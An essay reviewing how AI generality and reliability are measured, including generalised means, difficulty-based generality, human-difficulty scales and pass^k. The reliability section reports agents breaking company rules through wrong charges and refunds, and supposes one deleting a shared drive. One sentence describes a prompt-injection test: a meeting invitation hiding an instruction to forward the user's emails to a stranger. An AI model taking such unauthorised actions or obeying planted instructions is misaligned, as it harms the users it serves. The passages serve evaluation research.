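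Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten domains equally to give priority to breadth, and say that other weights could be reasonable. Equal weighting is common in everyday rankings of AI models. Version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, for instance, gave the same weight to each of four categories, as The Decoder reported. But researchers who start from the same theory of human abilities can make different choices. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) and *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) both leave memory and speed out of their measure of generality and assess them separately, while including sensory and motor skills. Under that scheme, GPT-5's zero for memory storage would not lower its generality. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) reduce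 the ten domains to two, reasoning in new situations and acquired knowledge, although their purpose is to model how AI affects people's thinking, not to rank machines.

### Means that penalise a weak domain

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fares Fourati keeps the ten domains but replaces the plain average with a family of averages called generalised means. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalised mean is

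M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

In words, raise every score to the power p, take the ordinary average of the results, and then undo the power. The exponent p controls how far a high score can offset a low one. Here is what happens to two systems that were each tested in two domains:

| Exponent p | Name of the mean | Scores of 90 and 10 | Scores of 50 and 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic (the plain average) | 50 | 50 |
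| 0 | Geometric | 30 | 50 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 18 | 50 |
| Minus infinity | Minimum | 10 | 50 |

The even system always scores 50, while the uneven system's score falls as p falls. The formula doesn't work at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of all the scores multiplied together. At p = −1 the result is the harmonic mean, which also gives the average speed of a round trip. Someone who drives to a town at 90 kilometres an hour and back at 10 averages 18, because the return takes 90% of the time. As p approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the worst score, which is the only one that counts under Majumdar's worst-case standard.

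Fourati finds the minimum too crude, because it changes only when the worst domain improves, and the plain average too forgiving of weak domains. So he calculates the mean for every exponent p from −1 to 1, plots the results as a curve, and takes the curve's average height, which is the area under it divided by its width.

| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
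| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5 thus drops from more than half the maximum score to about a quarter. Fourati attributes the starting figure of 58 to Hendrycks and colleagues, but the rows in their score table add up to 57. The finer scores in Fourati's own appendix give the same total, so his main calculation must use a higher figure for some domain than his appendix does. The discrepancy has little effect, since the scores in the table above give an area of 23 instead of 24.

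### The floor

Scores of zero cause a much larger problem. If one score is zero, the product of all ten is zero, and so is the geometric mean, however good the other nine are. The harmonic mean would require dividing by zero. Fourati therefore replaces every zero with one millionth, which he describes as a minimal detectable competence or a noise floor.

GPT-5's nine other scores, written as fractions of 1, multiply to about 0.0073. Multiplying this product by any chosen floor and taking the tenth root gives the geometric mean for that floor. The last column gives the area under Fourati's curve for the same published scores.

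| Floor used in place of zero | Geometric mean | Area |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 15% | 23% |
| One thousandth | 31% | 28% |
| One hundredth | 39% | 36% |

GPT-5's performance is the same in every row. No test of practical length could distinguish memory a millionth as good as an educated adult's from memory a hundredth as good, yet the geometric mean more than doubles between the two. The area varies less but still rises by half.

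A zero in these scores rarely means a complete absence of ability. A system that just misses both thresholds for common sense gets the same zero as one that guesses at random. This does limited harm in a plain average, where the all-or-nothing rule can lower the total by at most the two points that common sense is worth, but the geometric mean is extremely sensitive to differences near zero. Fourati simulates a future model identical to GPT-5 except that its memory storage has risen from 0 to 30 per cent, and he takes the large improvement as a sign that small gains in the weakest domain can matter a great deal. With the published scores, the plain average rises from 57 to 60 and the geometric mean from 15 to 54. But the first percentage point of memory accounts for 24 points of the geometric mean's 39-point gain.

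The result also depends on how the domains are divided. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that CHC theory has one broad ability for long-term storage and retrieval, which the AI framework splits in two. If a tester merges the two and gives GPT-5 the average of its scores, 20 per cent, no domain scores zero and no floor is needed. GPT-5's geometric mean over the nine domains is then 54 per cent instead of 15.

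Drawing finer boundaries instead lowers the scores. Fourati recalculates each domain score as a geometric mean of the skills inside it. On-the-spot reasoning falls from 70 per cent to 19 with the original weights, or to 5 without them. Auditory processing falls from 60 to nearly zero, because GPT-5 scored nothing for rhythm, musical judgement or telling speech sounds apart. He concludes that even 24 per cent is an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence, which seems too strong. Any list of abilities, including any person's, will contain a zero if someone divides it finely enough, so a strict mean partly measures how many categories the tester uses.

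### Evidence from other benchmarks

Fourati argues that his measure matches demanding independent tests better than the plain average does. GPT-5's area of 24 is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, where one version scored about 18 per cent and another about 10. GPT-4's area of 7 is close to its 6 per cent on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

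This is very thin evidence, because it covers only two models, each compared with a different test. There is also no reason to equate 18 per cent of a set of puzzles with 18 per cent of general intelligence, since a harder set would have given the same model a lower score. ARC-AGI-2 scores have also risen quickly, from 17.6 per cent for GPT-5.1 to 54.2 per cent for GPT-5.2 Pro according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, so the match would hold only if the area had risen about as steeply. Showing that the area predicts anything would require scoring many models both ways and checking which number predicts their results on new tasks.

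Fourati's second test is more informative because it has more data and no zero scores. It uses published results for four models on 17 benchmarks, taken from Google DeepMind's evaluation report on Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science, coding, tool use, images, video and long documents. Gemini 3 Pro comes first whichever exponent is used for the mean, and also on the plain average. Its area is 67 per cent.

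The choice of average does change the order of two other models. GPT-5.1 leads Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the plain average, 58.2 to 56.5, but trails it on the harmonic mean, 10.8 to 16.8. Most of the reversal comes from two benchmarks. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find things on a computer screen, Claude scored 36.2 per cent and GPT-5.1 only 3.5, a real gap that a measure of evenness should reflect. On MathArena Apex, a set of very hard contest problems, Claude scored 1.6 per cent and GPT-5.1 scored 1.0.

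The harmonic mean averages the reciprocals of the scores, and 1/1.0 and 1/1.6 are further apart than 1/3.5 and 1/36.2. So it gives more weight to the second difference, which is only 0.6 points and could easily be luck, than to the first, which is almost 33 points. Both models also did very badly on the contest problems, but nearly all people would too, and failing at something extremely difficult doesn't show that a model lacks a basic faculty. A strict mean is only meaningful if the scores are for tasks of comparable difficulty.

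### Notes, tools and bottlenecks

People often make up for their weaknesses. A doctor with a poor memory for names can keep good notes, and her patients won't think less of her medicine. Software can similarly help a language model by saving past conversations and searching them later. *Beyond Recall* (2026) gives published scores of 68 to 85 per cent for such systems on LongMemEval, a test of memory across many chat sessions. However, the test only covers facts that someone stated in an earlier conversation. A system could do well on it without having learned how a person thinks, just as a stranger could learn the patients' allergies from the doctor's notes without learning how to reassure them.

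Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds of this kind "capability contortions" and discuss two. The first is developers' use of a very large context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, in place of long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this is expensive, can overload the model's attention and breaks down on tasks that take days or weeks. The second is the use of a search tool to correct a model's unreliable recall. They argue that this hides the lack of any memory that grows with experience.

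These are good criticisms of particular tools, but they don't justify ruling out all tools. An efficient notebook that still worked after a year would answer almost all of the objection, at least for anyone who defines intelligence by results. The framework is also inconsistent about tools. It forbids search in the test of common sense but allows it in the test of current affairs, presumably because an educated adult would also look up today's news.

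A human case also counts against forbidding compensation. If a history professor has been deaf from birth and, for simplicity, we give her full marks in the other nine domains, her plain average is 90 per cent. Her geometric mean, with Fourati's floor, is 25 per cent, and her harmonic mean is practically zero. Nobody would accept either figure as a measure of her general intelligence. Fourati could reply that hearing is not an essential faculty, which is surely right, but it is one of his ten domains. He would need a way to decide which faculties are essential, and the formula doesn't provide one.

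The case against compensation is that some weaknesses limit everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part holds back the rest. Fourati adds evidence from psychology that poor working memory or slow processing can limit how well people reason and learn. An office assistant who forgot every client and instruction overnight would be of little use, no matter how well he wrote.

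Whether a weakness is a bottleneck depends on the task, though. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics with no ability to store new memories, so memory storage can't be a bottleneck for mathematics problems that fit into one session. It might well be one for a proof that takes a year, but Fourati's formula applies the same penalty in both cases. The formula also risks counting a weakness twice. If poor memory makes a system worse at planning, a long enough planning test will already lower its planning score, and a strict mean then penalizes the low memory score as well.

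### Abilities that support one another

Reynolds tries to find out how abilities depend on each other instead of assuming it. He treats general intelligence as what philosophers of science call a homeostatic property cluster, a set of properties that occur together because something keeps them together. Biological species are the standard example. Robins share a shape, a song and a diet because they have common ancestors and breed with one another, and a robin with an odd song is still a robin. Reynolds thinks intelligence likewise consists of abilities together with whatever maintains them, such as forming lasting memories or the habit of noticing mistakes.

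Some abilities should therefore count for more than others. The ideal experiment for setting their weights would weaken one ability in a system and measure how far the others fall. Reynolds proposes using provisional weights until someone does this. Between 60 and 90 per cent of each weight comes from how strongly the ability correlates with g in people, and the rest from a judgement about which abilities the others rely on. In his example, reasoning gets 14 per cent, general knowledge and mathematics 13 each, working memory 12, reading and writing together 12, vision and hearing 8 each, storage and retrieval 7 each, and speed 6.

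Reynolds begins by complaining that a system with no memory storage loses only ten points, but under his example weights it loses only seven, and GPT-5's score rises from 57 to about 64 per cent. He also claims that his weighting rewards memory storage more than auditory processing, but his own list gives auditory processing slightly more weight.

The problem is probably the correlations with g, which come from differences between people. Almost everyone who takes an intelligence test can remember yesterday, so the correlations show what tends to go with a somewhat better or worse memory and contain very little information about having none. An ability could be indispensable and still correlate only modestly with g, just as a car needs wheels but the number of wheels doesn't explain why some four-wheeled cars are faster than others.

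Reynolds's second proposal is more promising. He wants testers to measure whether abilities last, using three indices that each run from 0 to 1:

- Profile stability compares a system's ten scores before and after a disturbance, such as a delay or the loss of a tool, by calculating their correlation. If every score halves, the correlation is still perfect, so Reynolds reports the change in the overall level separately.
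- Durable learning measures how much of a lesson survives. The tester teaches the system something, checks it at once, and checks again after one, three and seven days in fresh sessions without tools. A system that scores 80 per cent on the day and then 60, 40 and 20 has kept three quarters, a half and a quarter of what it learned, so its index is 0.5.
- Error decay measures how much a system improves over about five attempts with feedback, with a deduction if it slips back along the way.

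He combines the three scores with a geometric mean because he thinks strength in one can only partly offset weakness in another. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.55, compared with 0.67 for a plain average. The floor is a bigger problem here because there are only three scores. If durable learning is zero and the other two scores are 0.9, the combined index is about 0.01 with a floor of one millionth and 0.20 with a floor of one hundredth.

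Reynolds also suggests an experiment to tell whether a tool extends an ability or only covers for its absence. The tester runs the same tasks with all the tools, then with damaged tools (such as a database with 30 per cent of its entries wrong or missing), and then with none. In his invented example, two systems both start at 80 per cent on recall. One falls to 70 with a damaged database and 65 without it, so the database was helping an ability the system already had. The other falls to 45 and then 20, so most of its recall depended on the database. As a rule of thumb, he counts losses of less than 20 points at each step as real compensation, and a loss of more than 30 at the first step or near-total collapse at the second as a contortion.

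This experiment is a much better way to settle the question than choosing an exponent, because it can give different answers for different tools and tasks. But it measures dependence, which isn't always a defect. A very short-sighted reader would do badly if the tester took away her glasses, but she can still read with them. The more likely she is to lose them, the more her dependence matters. A developer who can guarantee that a model's notes will always be available can reasonably count them. Otherwise, the developer should also report the score without them.

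## How does the difficulty of tasks enter the definition?

A pupil may score 90 per cent in history and 40 per cent in physics only because the physics exam was harder. AI scores can differ between domains for the same reason, since the people who write the tests don't work to a common level of difficulty. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines generality in terms of difficulty instead of domains. Under this definition, an agent is fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty, even if that level is low.

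### Two agents with the same average

In the main example, two agents attempt six tasks with four questions each. Agent A gets two or three questions right in every task. Agent B gets all four right in three tasks, three right in another, and none right in the remaining two. Both answer 15 of the 24 questions correctly, for an average score of 0.625.

B fails mostly on hard questions. It is consistently good at the easy ones, and its success drops sharply as the difficulty rises. A makes mistakes at every level, including the easiest. When we sort the 24 questions into four subjects that cut across the six tasks, A gets every question in one subject wrong. A still looks more general when we compare scores by task, because its scores hardly vary (the variance is 0.016, against 0.203 for B). Each task happened to mix the failed subject with others, which hid the gap.

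So B is the more general agent once difficulty counts. The example also shows that variance is a fragile measure of evenness, because it depends on how the tester groups the questions. If the tester treats all 24 questions as one group, both agents have the same variance.

One reason to want success on the easy tasks first is that an agent with limited effort can master more of them. Suppose ten tasks take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 units of effort to master, and an agent has 15 units. It can master the five easiest tasks, or only the two that take 7 and 8. The five are the better choice if all ten tasks come up equally often and are equally valuable. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues state both conditions, and they matter a great deal. A surgeon, for example, earns her living from a few very difficult tasks and would be worse off giving them up for a larger number of easy ones.

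### Measuring capability and generality separately

The measure starts with a number h for the difficulty of each item. At each difficulty, the tester calculates ψ(h), the share of items that the agent gets right. Plotting ψ against h gives a curve of success against difficulty, and everything else comes from that curve:

- Capability is the area under the curve, Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh.
- The first moment, M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh, counts each success in proportion to its difficulty.
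- Spread is S = √(2M − Ψ²).
- Generality is 1/S.

An agent that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it has a curve shaped like a single downward step. The curve's first moment, M, is half the square of the agent's capability, so the agent's spread is zero and its generality is infinite. If the agent then loses some easy successes and gains equally many hard ones, the area under the curve stays the same, but M and the spread both rise.

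Here are three agents on a test with difficulties from 0 to 10. All have a capability of 5.

| Agent | What it solves | M | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step agent | Everything up to 5, nothing above | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Half-and-half agent | Half the items at every difficulty | 25 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Upside-down agent | Nothing up to 5, everything above | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

A plain average would give all three agents 50 per cent if the test had equally many items at each difficulty.

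The formula for spread has a simple meaning in one important case. Suppose an agent has a difficulty limit for each kind of task, always succeeding below it and always failing above it, and the test has equally many items of each kind at every difficulty. Capability is then the average of the limits, and spread is their standard deviation. An agent with a limit of 3 in half the kinds of task and 7 in the other half has a capability of 5 and a spread of 2. Spread therefore measures how evenly an agent performs across domains, in units of difficulty instead of marks, and the tester can calculate it without knowing where one domain ends and the next begins.

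The spread still depends on the mix of items. If nine items in ten at every difficulty are mathematics, an agent that can do all the mathematics and nothing else has a spread of 3. If only half the items are mathematics, the same agent has a spread of 5. The curve also can't separate unevenness from unreliability. An expert in half of all subjects who knew nothing about the rest would have the half-and-half curve, and so would an agent that succeeded half the time at everything. A tester would have to repeat the items to tell the two agents apart.

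A more awkward problem is that the raw formula gives high generality scores to agents that can do almost nothing. For example, a chess program might take a test in which one item in a hundred at every difficulty up to 10 is about chess. If it solves all the chess items and nothing else, its capability is 0.1 and its spread is about 1. An agent whose success declines steadily, from certain at difficulty 0 to impossible at 10, has a capability of 5 and a spread of 2.9. The raw formula absurdly makes the chess program nearly three times as general as this agent.

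Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also provide a normalised version, which compares an agent's spread with the smallest and largest spreads possible at the same capability and runs from −1 to +1. The step agent gets +1, the half-and-half agent 0 and the upside-down agent −1. The chess program now gets 0 and the steadily declining agent about 0.8, which is much more sensible. This version is the better choice for agents of very different capability.

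### A formula that loses the distinction

Dhar and colleagues also want evaluators to look at the whole curve, and they present their measure of spread as following the one from 2021. But the first version of their paper has a different formula:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² × ψ(h) dh

Here h̄ is the average difficulty of the agent's successes. The expression is a second central moment, which measures how tightly the difficulties of those successes cluster around their average, whether that average is high or low.

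In the example above, the step agent and the upside-down agent both get a spread of 3.2, while the half-and-half agent gets 6.5. Dhar and colleagues argue that averages are inadequate because two systems can have the same mean even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. But their formula rates the step agent and the upside-down agent, which are such a pair, as equally general.

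The formula also penalises an agent for solving harder tasks. An agent that solves everything up to 10 has a spread of 9.1, so its generality is about a third of the step agent's, even though it can do everything the step agent can and more. Dividing by the area under the curve, which turns the integral into an ordinary variance, doesn't fix either fault. Dhar and colleagues' argument for using the whole curve is sound, but it needs the 2021 formula.

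### Experiments with people, animals and programs

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 23 mazes to 496 people. Each maze was a lattice with yellow dots on it, and a person succeeded by finding a route that collected as many dots as possible. A maze's difficulty depended on factors such as its size and the number of steps. The average normalised generality was 0.31, so people tended to do better on easier mazes, but far from consistently. It was below zero for 66 people, who did relatively well on the hard mazes and badly on the easy ones. They may have used strategies that suited only some mazes, such as always heading for the nearest dots. With only 23 mazes each, a few careless slips could also have produced these scores.

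Capability and generality were almost unrelated in this group, with a correlation of 0.03. The more capable people were no less general, at least on mazes and with this measure of generality. This result bears on Spearman's hypothesis that general ability matters less among more able people.

A second experiment compared 48 people with 12 programs on predicting a letter or filling a gap in a series of letters. It measured the difficulty of each series with a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that also counts the computation needed to produce the series. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions were highly capable but less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that fitted their pattern but failed on simple ones that didn't. MagicHaskeller, a program that writes other programs and was not designed for letter series, was near the middle of the human range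 in both capability and generality. More capable people also tended to be more general (the correlation was 0.36).

The letter series also show how easily a short test can mislead. Some programs answered every series with the same letter. Most of them had low generality, as they should, but the one that always answered "a" scored higher because "a" happened to be the answer to a few easy series.

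In a benchmark of simple learning environments, people and a basic learning algorithm had similar capability, but the algorithm was more general. In object recognition, people came first on both measures. The object recognition data came from 1,472 people, five macaques and six neural networks, who saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it had shown. Only the people and the monkeys were consistently good at the easiest pictures. Capability and generality correlated at 0.92, but that figure covers just eight groups and a narrow range of difficulty, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suspect that the study's design may have caused the correlation.

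These results, especially those for the letter programs, support the claim that capability and generality can vary separately. But each experiment uses only one kind of puzzle. A program that solved every maze up to some size would get perfect generality on the maze test even if it couldn't solve any letter series. A tester could apply the formula to a much wider range of items, but would need a difficulty scale that works for all of them.

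### Choosing the difficulty scale

Another experiment shows how much generality depends on the scale used for difficulty. Ten rats had to tell a new odour from ones they had smelled before, with up to 72 odours to remember. If difficulty is the number of odours, the rats had low generality, because their success hardly fell as the number grew. This may mean that rats are erratic, but it is at least as plausible that the number of odours isn't what makes the task hard for a rat, in which case the low score results from the choice of scale.

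Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used two scales of difficulty to analyse a test of 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species. On one scale, a flower is difficult if many of the ten flowers most similar to it belong to other species. On the other, it is difficult if a decision tree needs many questions to identify it. Switching scales changed which program was the most general and which was the most capable, even though the flowers and the programs' answers stayed the same.

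Rescaling difficulty can change an agent's capability even if the order of the items stays the same. Suppose one agent solves everything up to difficulty 5, while another solves everything up to 3 and half the items from 3 to 8. Their capabilities are 5 and 5.5. If we count the stretch from 5 to 8 as one unit of difficulty instead of three, the second agent's capability falls to 4.5 and the ranking reverses. Perfect generality depends only on the order of the items, because stretching the scale leaves a perfect step intact.

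The order of difficulty is open to dispute, however. A pocket calculator can multiply two eight-digit numbers but can't tell a cat from a dog. People find the multiplication very hard and recognising the cat very easy, so on a human scale the calculator resembles the upside-down agent. If difficulty is measured in elementary computing steps, the multiplication is easy and recognising the cat is hard, because it takes many millions of them. The calculator then succeeds on the easy item and fails on the hard one, just as a general agent should. Any agent would look perfectly general on a scale that rated whatever it could do as easy. Testers therefore have to choose the scale before they see the results, and for reasons unrelated to the agent they are testing.

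For many purposes, it is natural to measure difficulty by what humans find hard, even if this scale corresponds to nothing inside the machine. People decide what to delegate by analogy with other people. Someone who has watched a new colleague solve a difficult tax problem will assume that he can add up a column of figures. The same assumption about a language model is safe only if the model is more reliable on tasks that humans find easier.

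### Errors on easy tasks

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) studied several families of language models, including versions that developers had enlarged or adjusted with human feedback. Tasks that were easy for people were also easy for the models, so a human scale of difficulty fits the models at least roughly. But the larger and more heavily adjusted models still made errors in every range of easy tasks.

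On the curve, success falls as human difficulty rises, but it doesn't start at 100 per cent. Suppose, for example, that a large model solves 90 per cent of items at every difficulty up to 8 and nothing beyond. Its capability is 7.2 and its spread is 2.4. A smaller model that solves everything up to 5 has a capability of only 5, but its spread is zero. The large model is the better choice for hard problems whose answers can be checked, and the small one is better for easy jobs that nobody will check. An average over all difficulties would rank the large model higher in both cases.

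The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes on the same easy items. Evaluations of newer models should check whether the errors on easy items have disappeared, because a higher overall score would not show this.

### Scales of human difficulty

Comparing domains requires difficulty to mean the same thing in each. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, try to achieve this with 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual an item is and how much work it contains. Each item gets a level from 0 to 5 or above on every scale. As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten can solve an item at level 2, one in a hundred at level 3, one in a thousand at level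 4 and one in ten thousand at level 5. A level-4 item in history and a level-4 item in physics should therefore be solvable by about the same share of people.

They applied the scales to 16,108 items from 20 existing benchmarks and tested 15 language models. For each model and scale, they drew a curve of success against difficulty and took the area under it as the model's ability, which is the same idea as capability in the 2021 measure. This ability corresponds roughly to the difficulty level at which the model succeeds half the time. To keep the scales separate, they counted an item towards a level on one scale only if its demands on every other scale were no higher than that level.

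One of their examples answers the question about the pupil's history and physics marks. A 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored between 13 and 91 per cent on four benchmarks that all supposedly test reasoning:

| Benchmark | Score |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% |
| GPQA | 59.1% |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% |

Yet the model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were nearly equal, at 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2. A typical GSM8K item demands only 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, whereas OlymMATH Hard items demand around 4 and sometimes 5. GPQA demands less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but it also requires a lot of scientific knowledge. Most of the apparent unevenness in the model's reasoning came from these differences in what the tests demand.

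The preprint of this work, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), describes the reverse case, in which the score changes but the ability does not. A large model from Meta's Llama family answered 62 per cent of a set of science items correctly, and its ability in natural science was 4.3. If a tester added 500 copies of each level-5 item, the score would drop below 40 per cent but the ability would stay at 4.3. The example is a little too easy, since copying every level-5 item the same number of times can't change the success rate at that level. New level-5 items could change it if they were harder or easier than the old ones.

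The scales depend on accurate levels, and there are reasons to doubt that the levels are accurate. The language model GPT-4o assigned the levels using written descriptions with three sample items per level. Five of the researchers checked 900 of its ratings and found an average agreement of 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good. But this only shows that people and GPT-4o read the descriptions in the same way. Nobody gave the items to 10,000 people to see how many could solve them, and Zhou and colleagues leave proper calibration to future work.

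One of their examples suggests that it is needed. They say that the Sally–Anne task, in which a child has to work out where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved, may be at level 4 for understanding other minds. By the rule of thumb, only one person in a thousand should be able to solve it, but most five-year-olds can.

Rarity is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Fewer than one person in a thousand worldwide could answer a simple question in Norwegian, but a Norwegian child could answer it easily. A model trained on text in many languages would get credit for a rare achievement only because it had an unusual opportunity to learn. The problem is worst for the knowledge scales and probably much smaller for reasoning.

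The scales do predict success on items that a model hasn't attempted. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor for each model, using only each item's levels on the scales and how easy it was to guess. Given one item that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the predictor rated success as more likely on the first about 84 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The figure was 81 per cent for kinds of task that the predictor hadn't seen and 75 per cent for new benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones.

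This is good evidence that difficulty as people understand it predicts much of where language models fail. It isn't evidence that items are hard for models for the same reasons they are hard for people, because some of the predictive power comes from how unusual an item is and how much work it contains. For example, if a model gets each of ten simple additions right 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all ten right only about 60 per cent of the time, even though no single addition has become harder.

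Several of the strongest models also have estimated abilities above 5, where the battery has very few items, so those estimates depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. Zhou and colleagues found that their predictions were less accurate on new benchmarks, with the largest decline for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. They attribute the overall decline mainly to training items that covered too few combinations of demands, and partly to a shortage of items hard enough to make the strongest models fail. All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, so this shortage will be more serious for later models.

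## Must a system succeed every time?

An expert in half of all subjects and an agent that succeeds half the time at everything can get the same score for generality, but the expert is easier to rely on. People can take questions outside its subjects to a different expert, but they can't avoid the erratic agent's failures unless they know in advance which attempts will fail.

### Repeating, rewording and attacking

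Suppose a tester wants to know how far she can rely on a calendar assistant. She can ask it the same question ten times. She can also reword the question, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) gives the example of changing "What's on my calendar tomorrow?" to "pls lmk what i have planned for the next day". She can change something irrelevant, such as the order of the columns in the table of appointments. Or she can try to cause a mistake, perhaps with a meeting invitation that contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's emails to a stranger.

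Lassiter and Bent use "reliability" for steady results over repetitions and "robustness" for success under changed conditions. Under a definition based on results, a trivially reworded request counts as a repetition, because the user wants the same thing both times. Deliberate attack is a much harsher test, because an attacker can search for an input that fools the system and then use it every time, even if that input might turn up only once in a million ordinary requests.

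### Scoring repeated success

Two systems can each succeed on 90 per cent of their attempts but differ in consistency. The first has a 90 per cent chance of success at every task, so if its attempts are independent, it will succeed eight times in a row only 43 per cent of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). The second always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, so it will succeed eight times in a row on 90 per cent of the tasks. An ordinary benchmark gives both systems the same score, as does Legg and Hutter's formula, which uses expected reward and therefore gives half credit for succeeding half the time.

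*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a score that separates the two cases. The benchmark simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, while the agent under test looks up orders or bookings, follows the company's rules and updates a database. The agent succeeds only if the database ends up exactly as it should and the agent has told the customer everything the task requires (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026).

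The score, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k attempts. If it succeeds in c out of n attempts, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The tester then averages over the tasks. For an agent that succeeds four times out of five, six of the ten possible pairs of attempts contain no failure, so pass^2 is 0.6. Only one of the five possible sets of four contains no failure, so pass^4 is 0.2.

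A similar-looking score, pass@k, requires only one success in k attempts. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task has a pass@8 of 99.6 per cent and a pass^8 of 0.4 per cent. Which score matters depends on whether someone can check the results before they are used. A mathematician with a program that verifies proofs can run the agent eight times and keep a proof that works. But if an airline's agent issues refunds without supervision, the airline has already paid by the time anyone notices a mistake.

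In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half the tasks and that its pass^8 score for the shop was below 25 per cent. Researchers still use the score. *CAST* (2026), for example, applies it to the original tasks and to an extended version with more varied customers and two more industries.

However, other researchers found errors in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, and *Lost in Simulation* argues that simulated customers are unreliable stand-ins for real ones. The simulated customer may also word its requests differently from one run to the next, in which case pass^k measures both how consistently a system handles the same request and how well it copes with rewording.

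### The components of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures are dangerous. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 airline tasks without known errors and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps.

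They ran every task five times, with the models' randomness setting at zero where they could control it. They also tried five rewordings of each task, gave the agent's tools a 20 per cent chance of failing, and changed formats, for example from 14:00 to 2:00 PM. After each task, they asked the model how confident it was that it had succeeded. They calculated twelve measures, in four groups, from the results.

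| Group | What it covers | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, similar steps and similar cost on repeated runs | Outcomes varied in all models; steps were similar but came in different orders |
| Robustness | Accuracy after tool failures, format changes and rewordings | Most models coped with failures and formats; rewordings hurt some models much more than others |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches success | Newer models judged their overall success rate better, but on GAIA were no better at telling which tasks they had failed |
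| Safety | How often and how badly the agent breaks rules | Newer models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

For each task, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because Rabanser and colleagues want to measure reliability separately from capability. If an agent always fails at the same tasks, its users can at least plan for those failures.

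Consistency is not fully separate from accuracy. An agent with an average success rate of 50 per cent can have any consistency from 0 to 1, but one with an average of 95 per cent can't score below 0.81. The lowest possible consistency therefore rises as accuracy approaches 100 per cent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but reply that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. They also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary because they have more ways to solve a problem. Another likely reason is that weak models fail at the same hard tasks every time.

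The robustness measures divide an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its original accuracy, so they can miss changes in which tasks it solves. Suppose an agent solves tasks 1 to 8 of ten in one wording and tasks 3 to 10 in another. Its accuracy is 80 per cent both times, so it looks perfectly robust, but its success on four of the tasks depends on the wording. Lassiter and Bent describe a stricter score that counts a task only if the agent succeeds under every variation, which would give this agent 60 per cent.

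Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA, but overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. This is good evidence that reliability doesn't automatically improve as much as capability does, though it comes from only two benchmarks, with one harness for each.

The overall score also doesn't quite suit a definition by results. Two ninths of it depends on whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time, but an agent that reaches the right result by a different route hasn't failed. Rabanser and colleagues agree that variety can be an advantage, as in brainstorming. They leave safety out of the overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. For example, two file-management agents may both succeed 80 per cent of the time, even though one occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder and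 the other occasionally deletes a shared drive.

### Time horizons at 50 and 80 per cent

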